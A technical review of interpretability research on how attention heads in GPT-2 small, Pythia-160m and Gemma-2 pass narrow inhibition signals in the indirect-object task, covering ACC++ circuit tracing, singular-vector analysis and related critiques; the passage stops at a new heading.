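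Softmax isn't linear, which makes it hard to divide the attention among many senders. The researchers replace it with relative attention, which is a token's score minus the average score of all the others. With $m$ tokens to choose from,

$$r_j = s_j - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i \neq j} s_i$$

The relative attention $r_j$ is linear, so it splits exactly into contributions from directions and senders. It is positive whenever token $j$ gets more than $1/m$ of the attention, which is the share it would get if the head attended evenly to all $m$ tokens. Removing enough signals to bring $r_j$ down to zero therefore guarantees that the token gets no more than this share.

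A token can have positive relative attention and still receive little attention. If three tokens have scores of 1, 3 and −6, the first has a relative attention of 2.5 but receives only 12% of the attention. So the method can keep removing signals long after the attention has dropped, and some of the signals it reports won't have been necessary.

This is a particular problem for inhibition. Suppose the last position can attend to 16 tokens. "Mary" has a score of 4, an inhibition signal has lowered the score of "John" from 5 to 3, and the other 14 tokens have scores of 0. "Mary" gets 62% of the attention, but would get only 25% without the signal. Relative attention averages the score of "John" with those of 14 tokens that each get little attention, so the signal accounts for only 0.13 of the total of 3.8, or 3.5%. A method that looks for the largest contributions could easily miss the signal.

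ACC also found what Franco and Crovella call control signals. These cause attention sinks, in which an idle head puts most of its attention on the first token. On IOI prompts in GPT-2, the signals are on the attended token's side. The paper's abstract describes "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads", and Franco and Crovella later reported that some of the singular vectors for these signals are nearly identical in many heads.

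The mover head's attention to the correct name therefore depends on how that name scores against the sink as well as against the other name. Shared directions of this kind might also help explain why so many pairs of heads in Wang's survey had composition scores far above chance but no known joint function, though nobody seems to have tested this.

### Pairing each sender with each direction

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, introduced a revised version called ACC++. It puts softmax back and considers every combination of a sender and a direction separately. For head 9.9 attending from "to" to the correct name, it works as follows:

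1. Split the stream vector at "to" into the outputs of all earlier components, which are the embeddings, the heads and the MLPs.
2. Project each output onto each of the 64 query-side directions. For a head in layer 9 this gives about 7,500 sender-direction pairs.
3. Calculate how much each pair adds to the score of every token that 9.9 can attend to.
4. Rank the pairs by their effect on the attention to the correct name.
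5. Remove pairs from the top of the ranking, recalculating the attention each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed pairs are the signals.

The same procedure works for the attended side, using the key-side directions. There, it removes a pair from all the tokens at once, because the tokens compete for attention.

The earlier version chose the senders and the subspace separately. If one head matters only along $a_1$ and another only along $a_2$, that approach gives all four head-direction pairs, while ACC++ can keep just the two that matter. This change and the better treatment of softmax make its circuits two to ten times smaller.

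The ranking in step 4 uses integrated gradients, which scales all the scores up gradually from zero, where every token gets equal attention, to their actual values. At each point it credits a pair for its effect on the attention to the chosen token $j$:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(c_j - \sum_i p_i(t)\,c_i\Big)\,dt$$

Here $c_i$ is what the pair adds to the score of token $i$, and $p_i(t)$ is the attention that token $i$ gets when all scores are multiplied by $t$. The sum is an average weighted by attention, so lowering the score of a token that would otherwise get substantial attention receives much more credit than lowering the score of one that would get little anyway. In the example above, the inhibition signal's share of the credit rises from 3.5% to about 21%.

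In the IOI experiments, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of available tokens, so with 16 tokens the removal stops once the attention falls below about 16%. Franco and colleagues chose this value from the distribution of attention weights and describe it as a heuristic. They calculate the ranking only once, not after each removal, so the method doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set of signals.

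The recalculation in step 5 covers only one head's attention formula, so it doesn't show how the rest of the model would respond. The researchers tested that separately on IOI. Removing or boosting ACC++ signals changed the model's performance substantially, while doing the same to random signals had a much weaker effect.

### What 9.9 receives under the two name orders

Franco and colleagues then built 3,000 IOI prompts using 15 different wordings, half with the correct name first and half with the repeated name first. They traced the circuit for each prompt that GPT-2 small answered correctly and grouped the circuits by how many connections and directions they shared. The circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order, and the wording made no clear difference. The split was less distinct when they compared only which heads appeared, so much of the difference lies in the signals the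 heads send.

To see where the groups differed, they took the most typical circuit from each. For every head, they summed the incoming signals at the attending position in each circuit and compared the two totals. Many heads, such as 5.9, received nearly the same signals under both orders. But the totals for 9.9 had a negative cosine similarity, so the signals it receives at the final "to" point in broadly opposite directions depending on which name came first.

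This agrees well with the scaling experiment, in which the sign of $\alpha$ determined which name 9.9 avoided. It's a stronger result because ACC++ used the model's own signals and considered every earlier component as a possible sender. But the comparison uses one typical circuit per order, so it doesn't show how much the reversal varies from prompt to prompt.

It's probably not just a change of sign, though. 9.9's key-side signals had a cosine similarity near zero between the two orders. If 9.9 matched a single key-side direction in both, the similarity would be 1 or −1. The two circuits must therefore rely at least partly on different key-side features, which a single switch between "first" and "second" wouldn't explain.

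The individual traces suggest what those features are. A typical prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a feature at "Kelly" that the researchers label "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6, which attends to the second "Jack", writes the same feature at "to". Head 9.9 matches the feature at "to" with the one at "Kelly" and copies "Kelly".

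The scaling experiment implied that 9.9's keys contain information about each name's position but didn't show where it came from. In this prompt, at least, other heads write that information at the name itself.

When the correct name comes first, as in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the highlighted features are vaguer, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". In both prompts, several MLPs also write a "proper noun" feature at the correct name. This feature matches a similar one at "to" and raises 9.9's attention to the name. Like the 12-dimensional subspace in the 2024 work, it would help 9.9 pick out names in general, while the positional features help it pick the right one.

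### Avoiding one name or seeking the other

Head 8.6 is an inhibition head, but in the trace it writes a description of the correct name, "Kelly". Franco and colleagues say that it suppresses "Jack" by writing the feature that matches "Kelly".

Softmax makes it hard to tell suppressing one name from promoting the other. Take three tokens, "John", "Mary" and one other word, with equal scores to begin with:

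| Change in scores | "Mary" | "John" | Other word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| "John" lowered by 2 | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| "Mary" raised by 2 | 79% | 11% | 11% |

In both of the last two rows, "Mary" gets 7.4 times as much attention as "John". If the head attended only to the two names, the rows would be identical. Only the other words distinguish the rows, gaining attention when the signal suppresses "John" and losing it when the signal promotes "Mary".

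The evidence so far mostly compares the two names. When Wang and colleagues patched the inhibition heads' output, attention to the first "John" rose, but it would have risen whether the signal promotes the correct name or suppresses "John". The inhibition score has the same limitation. The 2024 trace somewhat supports promotion, since head 8.6 contributes positively to the correct name's raw score, but the same signal might also raise the scores of many other tokens.

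Step 3 of ACC++ calculates how much 8.6's signal adds to each token's score, so comparing the amounts for "Mary" and "John" with the average for the other words would settle this. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

Longer lists could also separate the two. With three items, a signal meaning "avoid the first" would leave the second and third tied, and one meaning "seek the second" would favor the middle item. When Merullo and colleagues scaled one direction on the Laundry List task, 9.9 moved mainly to the first or last object. This fits neither meaning very well. It looks more like a scale from earlier to later, on which "second" is simply the later end when there are only two items. (That assumes the two methods found the same direction, which nobody has checked.)

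### How much weight the labels can bear

To label a signal, the researchers searched 10,000 passages of text for the token pairs in which it was most active, then asked a language model what the top 40 had in common. In their main automated survey, a second model judged whether each label fitted 20 of those examples better than 20 random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a label that beat chance. Beating chance is a low bar, and the median accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

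For the Jack and Kelly prompt, they used a stronger model to get better labels and didn't run the full scoring procedure. They describe their interpretations as "suggestive but not conclusive". But the passages behind the "second item" label are fairly persuasive. These passages include a "2" in computer code after a matching "1", a "y" after an "x", and the second of two numbered proteins. Names hardly appear, which supports the idea that this signal is about order rather than identity.

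The labels can't show a signal's sign, because the search ranks token pairs by multiplying their components along the query-side and key-side directions, and the product doesn't change if both components flip sign. So if the two name orders used one direction with opposite signs, the search would return the same passages for both, and the labels should be similar. The researchers highlight different labels for the two orders, which is another hint that more than the sign changes.

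### Why singular vectors might match features

All of these methods rely on singular vectors to separate signals. The SVD is a mathematical convenience, so it's not obvious that a model should store "second item" along a single singular vector. A head could just as well use a mixture of thirty. It seems even less likely that several features would each match a singular vector, because singular vectors are orthogonal and the features would have to be nearly orthogonal too.

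Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, offer an explanation. They treat each token as a sum of features, and suppose that a head should give a score of 1 when the attending token has feature $f$ and the attended token has feature $g$, and 0 otherwise. They prove that after training, QK has rank one and its query-side direction is proportional to

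$$f\,\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad \Sigma = \sum_i f_i^T f_i$$

where the sum runs over all the features that can appear in the attending token. The key side works the same way. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the singular vector points exactly along $f$.

If the features aren't evenly spread, the direction tilts away from the feature it detects. Suppose the head should respond to $f_1 = (1, 0)$ but not to $f_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $f_1$ and is perpendicular to $f_2$. The singular vector is then a good detector for $f_1$, because $f_2$ doesn't activate it, but it isn't a copy of $f_1$. An inhibition head's output direction might therefore differ somewhat from the direction that 9.9 reads, even if training had fitted them to each other perfectly.

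The researchers also trained a toy model in which they could see the features directly. It compressed 20 features into 10 dimensions while an attention head learned to respond to one particular pair. The head's top singular vectors lined up with that pair, and the other features became orthogonal to it, which reduced interference. When the model had 100 features, 50 dimensions and 20 relevant pairs, all 20 pairs lined up with singular vectors.

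During training, the singular vectors first lined up with the most important pair, and the next feature then shifted away from it. This movement may resolve the puzzle about right angles. When the researchers held the features fixed and made them about as uneven as their estimate for GPT-2's features, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the researchers couldn't compare the singular vectors with them. They instead tested a consequence, that attention should break down into a few large terms when only a few relevant features are present. It does in most of the IOI heads of GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M, the effect disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so it depends on the directions of the vectors and not just on the singular values.

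This is good evidence that heads use a small number of singular directions at a time, but weaker evidence that each direction is one feature. Franco and colleagues point out that some singular vectors may line up with directions shared by many features. Also, when a head responds to more features than it has dimensions, some features have to share directions.

A method that doesn't assume the match would be a useful check. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds a feature's subspace by comparing how queries and keys vary together under two conditions that differ only in that feature. Name order would suit this method well, because one can swap the two names without changing anything else. If the resulting subspace for 9.9 matched the directions that ACC++ selects, it would greatly strengthen the case that those directions are positional features.

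### What a fixed score and a trace can each show

The composition score needs no prompts, so it can find connections that a particular task hardly uses, such as the one from 8.3.0 to 9.9. It also gives one fixed direction per part, which made it possible to write to the channel by hand.

For a given prompt, a trace also shows how much a head writes, with which sign, and whether the attended token has anything for the signal to match. The directions in use depend on the input. But a trace can't show what a head would do on other prompts, and it leaves out signals that don't reach the threshold. Tracing 9.9 on ordinary web text could help with the open question about 8.3 by showing whether 9.9 uses what 8.3.0 writes on that text.

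*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes the reading and writing sides together. A head passes information between two tokens when they jointly activate a pair of QK singular vectors and the attended token also activates an input direction of the OV matrix. The first condition determines whether information can pass, and the second determines what information passes. For 8.6, that would mean tracing the signal from the second "Jack", through one part of 8.6's OV matrix, to a direction that 9.9 reads.

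Merullo and colleagues identified the output direction of 8.6.2, and ACC++ identifies the query-side directions of 9.9 along which 8.6 sends its signal. A simple measurement connecting the two is still missing. One could take the cosine similarity between them and check how much of 8.6's natural output along the ACC++ directions comes from part 8.6.2. If most of it does, the two methods have found the same channel, one starting from the sending head and the other from the receiving head. If it comes from many parts of 8.6, the part with the highest composition score carries only some of the signal.

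## Other models and the course of training

Nearly all the evidence for the channel so far comes from one fully trained model, GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues also looked for it in Pythia-160m, a model of similar size whose developers saved many checkpoints (snapshots of the model) during training. Studying Pythia-160m can therefore show whether a second model has such a channel and roughly when it forms.

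### One inhibition head in Pythia-160m

Merullo and colleagues ran path patching on IOI sentences, as Wang and colleagues had done for GPT-2 small, and found evidence for one inhibition head, 6.6, acting on mover head 9.5. As in GPT-2 small, a single rank-one part, 6.6.2, accounts for most of the signal. (Head numbers only give a location within one model, so 4.11 in Pythia has nothing to do with 4.11 in GPT-2.)

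In GPT-2 small, the clearest input to this part came from a duplicate-token head, but in Pythia it comes from induction head 4.11, which has a high value-composition score with 6.6.2. This fits *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which found no duplicate-token heads in Pythia-160m's IOI circuit, although larger Pythia models do use them. Merullo and colleagues didn't analyze the path from 4.11 any further, so the only evidence for that connection comes from the weights.

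Pythia's position encoding prevented the researchers from calculating query-composition scores for the connection from 6.6.2 to 9.5, so 6.6.2 presumably stood out by its effect on the mover head's attention. Pythia therefore provides a second example of a mostly one-dimensional inhibition signal, but it does not test again whether the weights alone can reveal such a signal.

It's also less clear which heads receive the signal. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses Tigges and colleagues' list of Pythia-160m's mover heads, which contains 8.2, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7 but not 9.5. All four come after layer 6, so 6.6 could feed them too. The paper also tested whether heads with the same assigned role can swap weights without changing the model's behavior much. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published role groups scored 0.21 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in Pythia-160m, while random groups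 scored around −0.25 in both. The roles therefore seem real in Pythia-160m, but less distinct than in GPT-2 small.

Pythia also has another way to avoid the repeated name. Its copy-suppression heads attend to earlier words that the model already predicts strongly and lower their scores. In GPT-2 small such heads lower the correct name and hurt performance, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they lower the wrong name, and that they do so without using the inhibition heads' output. The larger GPT-2 Medium has something similar. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found inhibition heads there that act on the mover heads' queries, plus a head, 19.1, that directly demotes the repeated name. In these models, the inhibition channel may do a smaller share of the work. (The GPT-2 Medium study examined whole heads, so it doesn't show whether the signal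 there is one-dimensional.)

Merullo and colleagues showed the three-dimensional map of list positions only for GPT-2 small, and no later study seems to have repeated it in another model. Pythia-160m would be an interesting case because it has only one known inhibition head, whereas the map used one direction from each of three. If 6.6.2 is Pythia's only inhibition direction, scaling it should mostly shift the mover head's attention between the ends of a list, as scaling one direction did in GPT-2.

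### When the channel forms

Merullo and colleagues followed the channel through 144 Pythia checkpoints, one per 1,000 training steps. They projected each checkpoint's activations onto part 6.6.2 from the fully trained model. In the trained model, sentences that require avoiding the first name fall on one side of the origin, those that require avoiding the second name fall on the other, and everything else stays near the origin.

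Separability is measured on pairs of IOI sentences that differ only in the order of the names. It is the extent to which the two sentences of a pair fall into different clusters. A pair with values of −3 and 3 would be separated, but one with values of 0.4 and 0.5 would not. If the clusters are the two sides of the origin, unrelated values would separate half the pairs by chance, so a separability of 50% wouldn't indicate a channel.

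Merullo and colleagues plot separability over training but don't say in the text at which step it rises. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia models of different sizes, the surrounding circuit's mover heads emerge after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learn the IOI task. At 2.1 million tokens per step, that is roughly steps 950 to 3,800 of 143,000, or within the first 3% of training. Only three of the checkpoints that Merullo and colleagues used fall in this window, too few to show the order of events there in detail.

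Another limitation of separability is that it always uses the final direction. If head 6.6 first wrote name order along a different direction and training then rotated it, the channel would appear to form later than it did. Running the SVD on every checkpoint and tracking the component that best separates the pairs would avoid this problem.

The researchers also edited the earlier checkpoints. If $\mathrm{OV}_t$ is the matrix of head 6.6 at step $t$, and $s\,u^T v$ is part 6.6.2 from the end of training, the edited matrix is

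$$\mathrm{OV}_t' = \mathrm{OV}_t \pm s\,u^T v$$

Adding the part strengthened the channel and made earlier checkpoints better at inhibition. Subtracting it made inhibition weaker.

The addition is the more informative edit. The new part writes $s\,(x \cdot u)\,v$ for each token that 6.6 attends to, so it can help only if 6.6 attends to useful tokens, their stream vectors already differ along $u$, and some later head already responds to $v$. If the edit works, much of the surrounding circuit must already be in place, which suggests that the lack of this part was what limited inhibition, at least for a time. But adding the part to a checkpoint that already has it just doubles the signal, so we learn little about formation from the result unless the checkpoint is early.

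Subtraction is harder to interpret. It removes the part exactly at the end of training, but at a checkpoint where the part hasn't formed, it adds a reversed copy, which pushes the mover head toward the wrong name. Inhibition could therefore fall even though the checkpoint had no channel to remove. Setting the coefficient along $u$ and $v$ to zero would better test whether an early checkpoint was using the part.

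Individual heads also change roles during training. In Pythia-160m, Tigges and colleagues found that head 4.6 became a mover head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Head 6.6 is in a later layer, so it can't have affected where head 4.6 attended, and at least one mover head therefore worked without the final channel for part of training.

The general mechanism was much more stable. Tigges and colleagues measured the damage from disrupting the inhibition heads' effect on the mover heads, as a share of the damage from disrupting all the earlier heads that could affect the mover heads. Once the circuit had formed, this share and similar ones for the circuit's other steps were generally above 50% and didn't shift dramatically when heads changed roles. The inhibition step therefore seems to last through training. But because the measure covers whole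 heads, it doesn't show whether the signal stayed in one direction or was one-dimensional from the start.

### Rotary position encoding

Instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream as GPT-2 does, Pythia and many later models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on its token's position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the attention score (leaving out biases) is

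$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{8}\,(x_i W_Q R_i)(x_j W_K R_j)^T = \frac{1}{8}\,x_i\,W_Q R_{i-j} W_K^T\,x_j^T$$

The matrix in the middle now depends on the distance $i-j$, so a head has a different QK matrix for every distance. Merullo and colleagues therefore couldn't calculate one query-composition or key-composition score that covered every distance. Value composition doesn't involve queries or keys, so they could still score 4.11 against 6.6.2.

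They mention scoring the query and key matrices separately as a possible workaround but didn't try it. For queries, the score of an output direction $v$ would be the length of $vW_Q$ divided by the size of $W_Q$. This score is the same at every position because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. However, it ignores whether any key matches the part of the query that $v$ changes.

For ACC++, Franco and colleagues found a way to keep one QK matrix per head by moving the rotation into the token vectors. Let $W^+$ be the pseudoinverse of $W$, a 64 by 768 matrix for which $W^+W$ is the identity. They replace the two stream vectors with

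$$y_i = x_i\,W_Q R_i W_Q^+, \qquad z_j = x_j\,W_K R_j W_K^+$$

Multiplying these by the ordinary QK matrix gives back the correct score, because each pseudoinverse cancels against the weight matrix next to it:

$$y_i\,W_Q W_K^T\,z_j^T = x_i\,W_Q R_i\,R_j^T W_K^T\,x_j^T = x_i\,W_Q R_{i-j} W_K^T\,x_j^T$$

The cancellation requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have full rank. They should also be well-conditioned, meaning that the ratio of each matrix's largest singular value to its smallest isn't too large, because otherwise the pseudoinverse magnifies rounding errors. Franco and colleagues checked this ratio in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160m and Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, and found it below 1,000 in every case.

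This works well for tracing a prompt, where every token's position is known. It doesn't produce the fixed score that Merullo and colleagues use, because the direction an inhibition head writes also passes through the rotation, which changes with distance. Suppose a head has two dimensions, and at distance 0 its QK matrix is $3a_0^T b_0 + a_1^T b_1$, where $W_Q$ reads off the components along $a_0$ and $a_1$. An earlier head that writes along $a_0$ scores 0.95. At a distance where the rotation reaches 90 degrees, the same output matches $b_1$ instead of $b_0$, and the score is 0.32. A weights-only search would have to average over distances or pick the ones that matter for the task.

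Rotation also allows a different kind of positional signal. GPT-2's channel relies on position information in the stream vectors at the two names. In Pythia, adding $v$ at the last position $n$ changes the score of token $j$ by $v\,W_Q R_{n-j} W_K^T x_j^T/8$, which can depend on distance even if the stream vectors are identical. Part 6.6.2 might therefore make the mover head favor the nearer or farther name even if no feature marks a name as "first" or "second". Moving the names farther from the end of the sentence without changing their order would help to test this.

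### Grouping by name order or by wording

When Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order. In Pythia-160m, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording of the prompt, with little sign of a consistent split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits separated somewhat by name order, but several groups contained both orders and different wordings.

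Pythia's lack of a split is compatible with a simple two-way switch, which Merullo and colleagues saw in 6.6.2. The grouping counts which combinations of sender, receiver and direction appear in each circuit and ignores their signs. If a channel used the same direction for both name orders and only reversed its sign, the two circuits would look the same on that connection. The grouping therefore doesn't establish that name order matters less in Pythia, or that a single positional channel is less important there. GPT-2's clean split fits the other evidence that more than a sign changes in that model.

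A closer comparison of two wordings also suggests that the differences in Pythia may have little to do with choosing between names. The people named are "working at the store" in one typical prompt and "commuting to the station" in the other. The circuits are very similar, and most of the strongest matches involve the same head carrying nearly the same signal. One difference is that the second prompt has an extra "to", and head 4.5 helps mark the final "to" as the one that introduces the recipient.

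The rotation might also explain some of the grouping. Numbering the tokens from 5 instead of 0 would leave every attention score in Pythia unchanged, because the distances between them stay the same. But it would rotate $y_i$ and $z_j$ further, which could change the singular directions found by the trace. Different wordings put the names and the final "to" at different positions, so the same signal could appear under different labels. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gemma-2 also uses rotary encoding and doesn't group cleanly by wording. Retracing the same prompts with shifted position numbers would measure this effect.

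Results from other languages partly fit this. Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, and found that the multilingual model mGPT uses mostly the same heads and MLPs in all four. Its circuits group first by name order and then by language, so some signals are shared across languages and others are specific to one. Gemma-2's circuits group by language but not by name order. mGPT uses the GPT-2 architecture, so the two models that add position vectors to the stream are also the two whose circuits group by name order, though with only four models this could easily be a coincidence.

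### Small models trained only on IOI

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* suggests that a model can do at least a very simple version of this task without an inhibition channel. Each prompt consists of a start marker, two names from a set of six, a repeat of one of them and an end marker. A model with one layer and two heads gets all 60 possible prompts right.

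One of the heads writes roughly the sum of the two names, and the other writes roughly the correct name minus the wrong one. When the model adds these outputs, the wrong name mostly cancels. With only one layer, no head can change another head's query, so this solution can't involve an inhibition channel. (The model saw all 60 prompts in training, so its perfect score doesn't show that it would generalize to new names.)

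A model with two layers of one head each uses query composition. Subtracting the first head's output from the second head's query input lowered accuracy by about 100 percentage points. Subtracting it from the value input lowered accuracy by 93 points, and subtracting it from the key input lowered accuracy by 27.

This shows that the second head depends heavily on its query input, but not that the first head inhibits anything. A model that had lost track of which name to avoid should still get about half the prompts right, so an accuracy near zero means that the subtraction pushed it toward wrong answers. The first head also differs from GPT-2's inhibition heads in that, from the end marker, it attends to both names in the opening pair rather than to the repeated name's second mention.

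The paper doesn't test whether the message between the heads fits in one direction. Its model's residual stream has only eight dimensions, so a narrow channel would be less surprising than in a wider model. A better comparison would be a wider two-layer model trained on sentences with varied lengths and many names. One could then remove single parts of the first head and see whether attention to the repeated name rises.

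## How narrow the signals between heads are

Merullo and colleagues call the inhibition channel low-rank because one part of an inhibition head's output accounts for most of that head's effect on head 9.9. The term could also suggest something broader, either that everything a head receives from all senders combined fits in a few directions, or that the residual stream as a whole carries little information.

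Neither broader claim follows from the narrow one, so the three claims need separate evidence. Suppose ten heads each send head 9.9 a message along a single direction, and the ten directions are at right angles. Each message is one-dimensional, but head 9.9 receives ten dimensions of input. If each of the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers of GPT-2 small had its own one-dimensional channel, there would be about 12 channels for every dimension of the residual stream.

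### One head's message to another

In 2024, *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* reported that a head attending strongly to a token usually relies on 20 or fewer of its 64 query-key directions, and often on just 2 or 3. The counts were also small on 256 passages of general text, so the result isn't specific to IOI. In 2026, Franco and colleagues found that most ACC++ signals use a single direction. This held for IOI and two other tasks, and for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

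GPT-2 small didn't change between 2024 and 2026, so the drop comes from the methods, partly because they count different things. The 2024 count covers every direction the receiving head uses for one pair of tokens, whichever component wrote to it, while ACC++ counts each sender separately. If 8.6 writes along two of 9.9's directions, 7.9 along one of the same two, and an MLP along a third, the 2024 count is 3, while ACC++ would report signals of 2, 1 and 1 dimensions.

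Both methods also favor small answers. The 2024 rule discards the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, and this leaves few terms even when there is no structure to find. Take 64 random terms from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their total has a standard deviation of 8. If it happens to be 8, the four largest terms together are about that size, so the rule keeps about four. If the total is 16, the rule keeps about nine. A count below 20 is therefore weak evidence of sparsity by itself. (The paper calls its rule "perhaps too permissive", but random terms pass for sparse under it too.)

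ACC++ has a similar problem. For a head in layer 9, it chooses the pairs with the largest effect from about 7,500 sender-direction pairs, so a strong sender with a wide message should appear several times. If it picked ten pairs at random instead, more than nine in ten of the senders would appear only once, and their signals would look one-dimensional. But ACC++ stops as soon as attention falls below the threshold, so it can miss part of a message. Suppose 16 tokens are available, "Mary" has a score of 4 made up of four equal contributions, and the other tokens have scores of 0. Removing three contributions lowers the attention to "Mary" from 78% to 15%, just below the threshold, so the fourth never appears in the trace.

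Two earlier results are better evidence, because the counting rules alone wouldn't produce them. When Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors, the sparse pattern disappeared. Removing the selected directions also does much more damage than removing random ones. Together, these results are good evidence that a few directions carry most of a typical attention signal. The claim that a single direction carries most of it depends much more on how one counts.

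### What a head needs in order to attend

The number of directions a head uses also varies a lot. The 2024 paper plotted which directions four heads used across 256 IOI prompts. The last column of the table below adds findings about each head's output from scoring the rank-one parts.

| Head | Directions it uses to attend | Parts of its output that stand out to a later head |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (duplicate-token) | Many | Two, for part 7.9.6 |
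| 4.11 (previous-token) | Mainly one | None, for head 5.5 |
| 8.6 (inhibition) | About six | One, for head 9.9 |
| 9.9 (mover) | More than 8.6, with 12 that recur often | Not scored |

The heads use these directions when they attend strongly to one token; otherwise, each head uses a small but entirely different set of directions.

Head 3.0 needs many directions because it has to detect that two tokens are the same. Suppose, for simplicity, that it reads the same directions $a_k$ on the query and key sides. If both positions hold the same vector $x$, the attention score is

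$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_k t_k\,(x \cdot a_k)^2$$

For matching tokens, no term can be negative, so the contributions from all the directions add up. For two different tokens, the products have mixed signs and largely cancel. A head with only one direction would confuse any two names with similar components along it, and each extra direction makes this confusion less likely.

One direction can supply most of head 4.11's raw score on the previous token, but other directions must help make that score the highest. The paper suggests that 4.11 needs only one direction because detecting adjacent tokens is a one-dimensional job. However, if the query's component along that direction keeps its sign, the direction ranks the tokens in the same order for every query. But the head has to score token 9 above token 10 when the query is token 10, and token 10 above token 9 when the query is token 11. The 2024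 count leaves out the other directions because it is based on one token's score, not on how that score compares with the others.

A head's input and output can also differ in width. Head 3.0 compares whole vectors but passes on little more than the fact that a token is a repeat. Head 4.11 seems to use a narrow input to decide where to attend, but it has to pass on which token came before, which probably takes many directions.

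The counts also cover only what determines attention. Head 9.9 copies names, so the vectors it copies from must distinguish every name it can output. That information enters through the value weights, which these traces leave out. Even if a few directions were enough to determine where 9.9 attends, they could not hold everything it receives.

The steering signal needs more than one direction. On the Laundry List task, Merullo and colleagues could move head 9.9's attention to middle objects with three inhibition directions but not with one. If all three lay along the same line, adding the second and third would have made no difference.

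### How many messages one prompt takes

A circuit can be large even when each signal in it is narrow. Its size can be measured in edges, where an edge is one component's signal to one head as that head attends to a particular token. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, ACC++ finds an average of 154 edges per prompt, compared with 639 for the earlier ACC method. The average fell from 354 to 147 in Pythia-160M and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

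Franco and Crovella were already looking for small sets with the earlier method, so the drop comes from the changes in ACC++, which pairs each sender with each direction and keeps the softmax. ACC++ agrees with published circuits about as well as the earlier method did, so most of the earlier method's extra edges were probably unnecessary for explaining attention.

Gemma's circuits also looked 11 times as large as GPT-2's under the old counts, but only 1.4 times as large under the new ones. Neither count is a fixed property of the model. A lower threshold would produce more edges, and ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write its signal, so the full computation involves more than these 154 messages.

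### Several functions in one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, asked how many singular directions GPT-2 small needs for a whole task. They applied the SVD to every head's QK and OV matrices and to the input and output matrices of every MLP. Each direction $k$ then got a mask value $m_k$ between 0 and 1, which they trained by gradient descent to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_m) + \lambda \sum_k m_k$$

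The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$, and is 0 when they are the same. The second term pushes the masks toward zero. In OV and MLP matrices, a masked direction gets its input from a corrupted version of the prompt that has a different answer. In QK matrices, masking just weakens the direction.

| Task | Sparsity | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
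|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 70% / 79% | 77% |
| Giving a number greater than one in the prompt | 95.2% | 0.23 | Not reported | 33% |
| Choosing a gendered pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 75% / 77% | 86% |

On IOI, about 9% of the directions preserve most of the model's behavior, though accuracy still drops by 9 points. The exact-match score seems to measure how often the two models give the same answer, and if so, about a quarter of the answers change. The 33% on the number task may be less serious than it looks, because many numbers can be correct there and a changed answer can still be right.

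Nine percent of a head's 64 directions is about six, similar to the count for head 8.6. GPT-2 small has about 37,000 singular directions in these matrices, so if the 9% applies to all of them together, over 3,000 remain across the whole model.

The corrupted prompts also make the set of remaining directions look smaller than the set the model uses. An IOI prompt and its corrupted version share most of their wording, so a masked direction that carries information common to both, such as "this token is a name", still gets nearly the right input. The masks for the OV and MLP matrices therefore mostly need to keep the directions that carry what differs between the two prompts.

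Ahmad and colleagues report that keeping the directions that survive reproduces the model's predictions much better than keeping those with the largest singular values or random ones. This fits the earlier finding that part 0 of an inhibition head poorly predicts what head 9.9 reads.

They then identified functions for several directions in mover head 9.6. The seventh direction separates names from actions, averaging 3.5 for names and −4.4 for words like "went" and "gave". The 28th also responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention than at the second. The top direction responds to the first token of the prompt, 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later tokens, and directions in other heads do the same.

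The first-token direction clearly does something different from the other two. It is less clear that those two have separate functions, since both are high for names. The SVD could have split one "name" feature between them. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, without formal justification, that singular directions correspond to meaningful, causally relevant functions.

The evidence that head 8.6 sends head 9.9 a narrow inhibition message is compatible with 8.6 having other functions. Head 9.9 might read only one of 8.6's 64 output directions, while an MLP reads another and the final prediction depends on a third. Head 8.6 may also do different things on other kinds of text. Calling it an "inhibition head" describes only the function that matters for IOI.

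### Are singular directions the right units?

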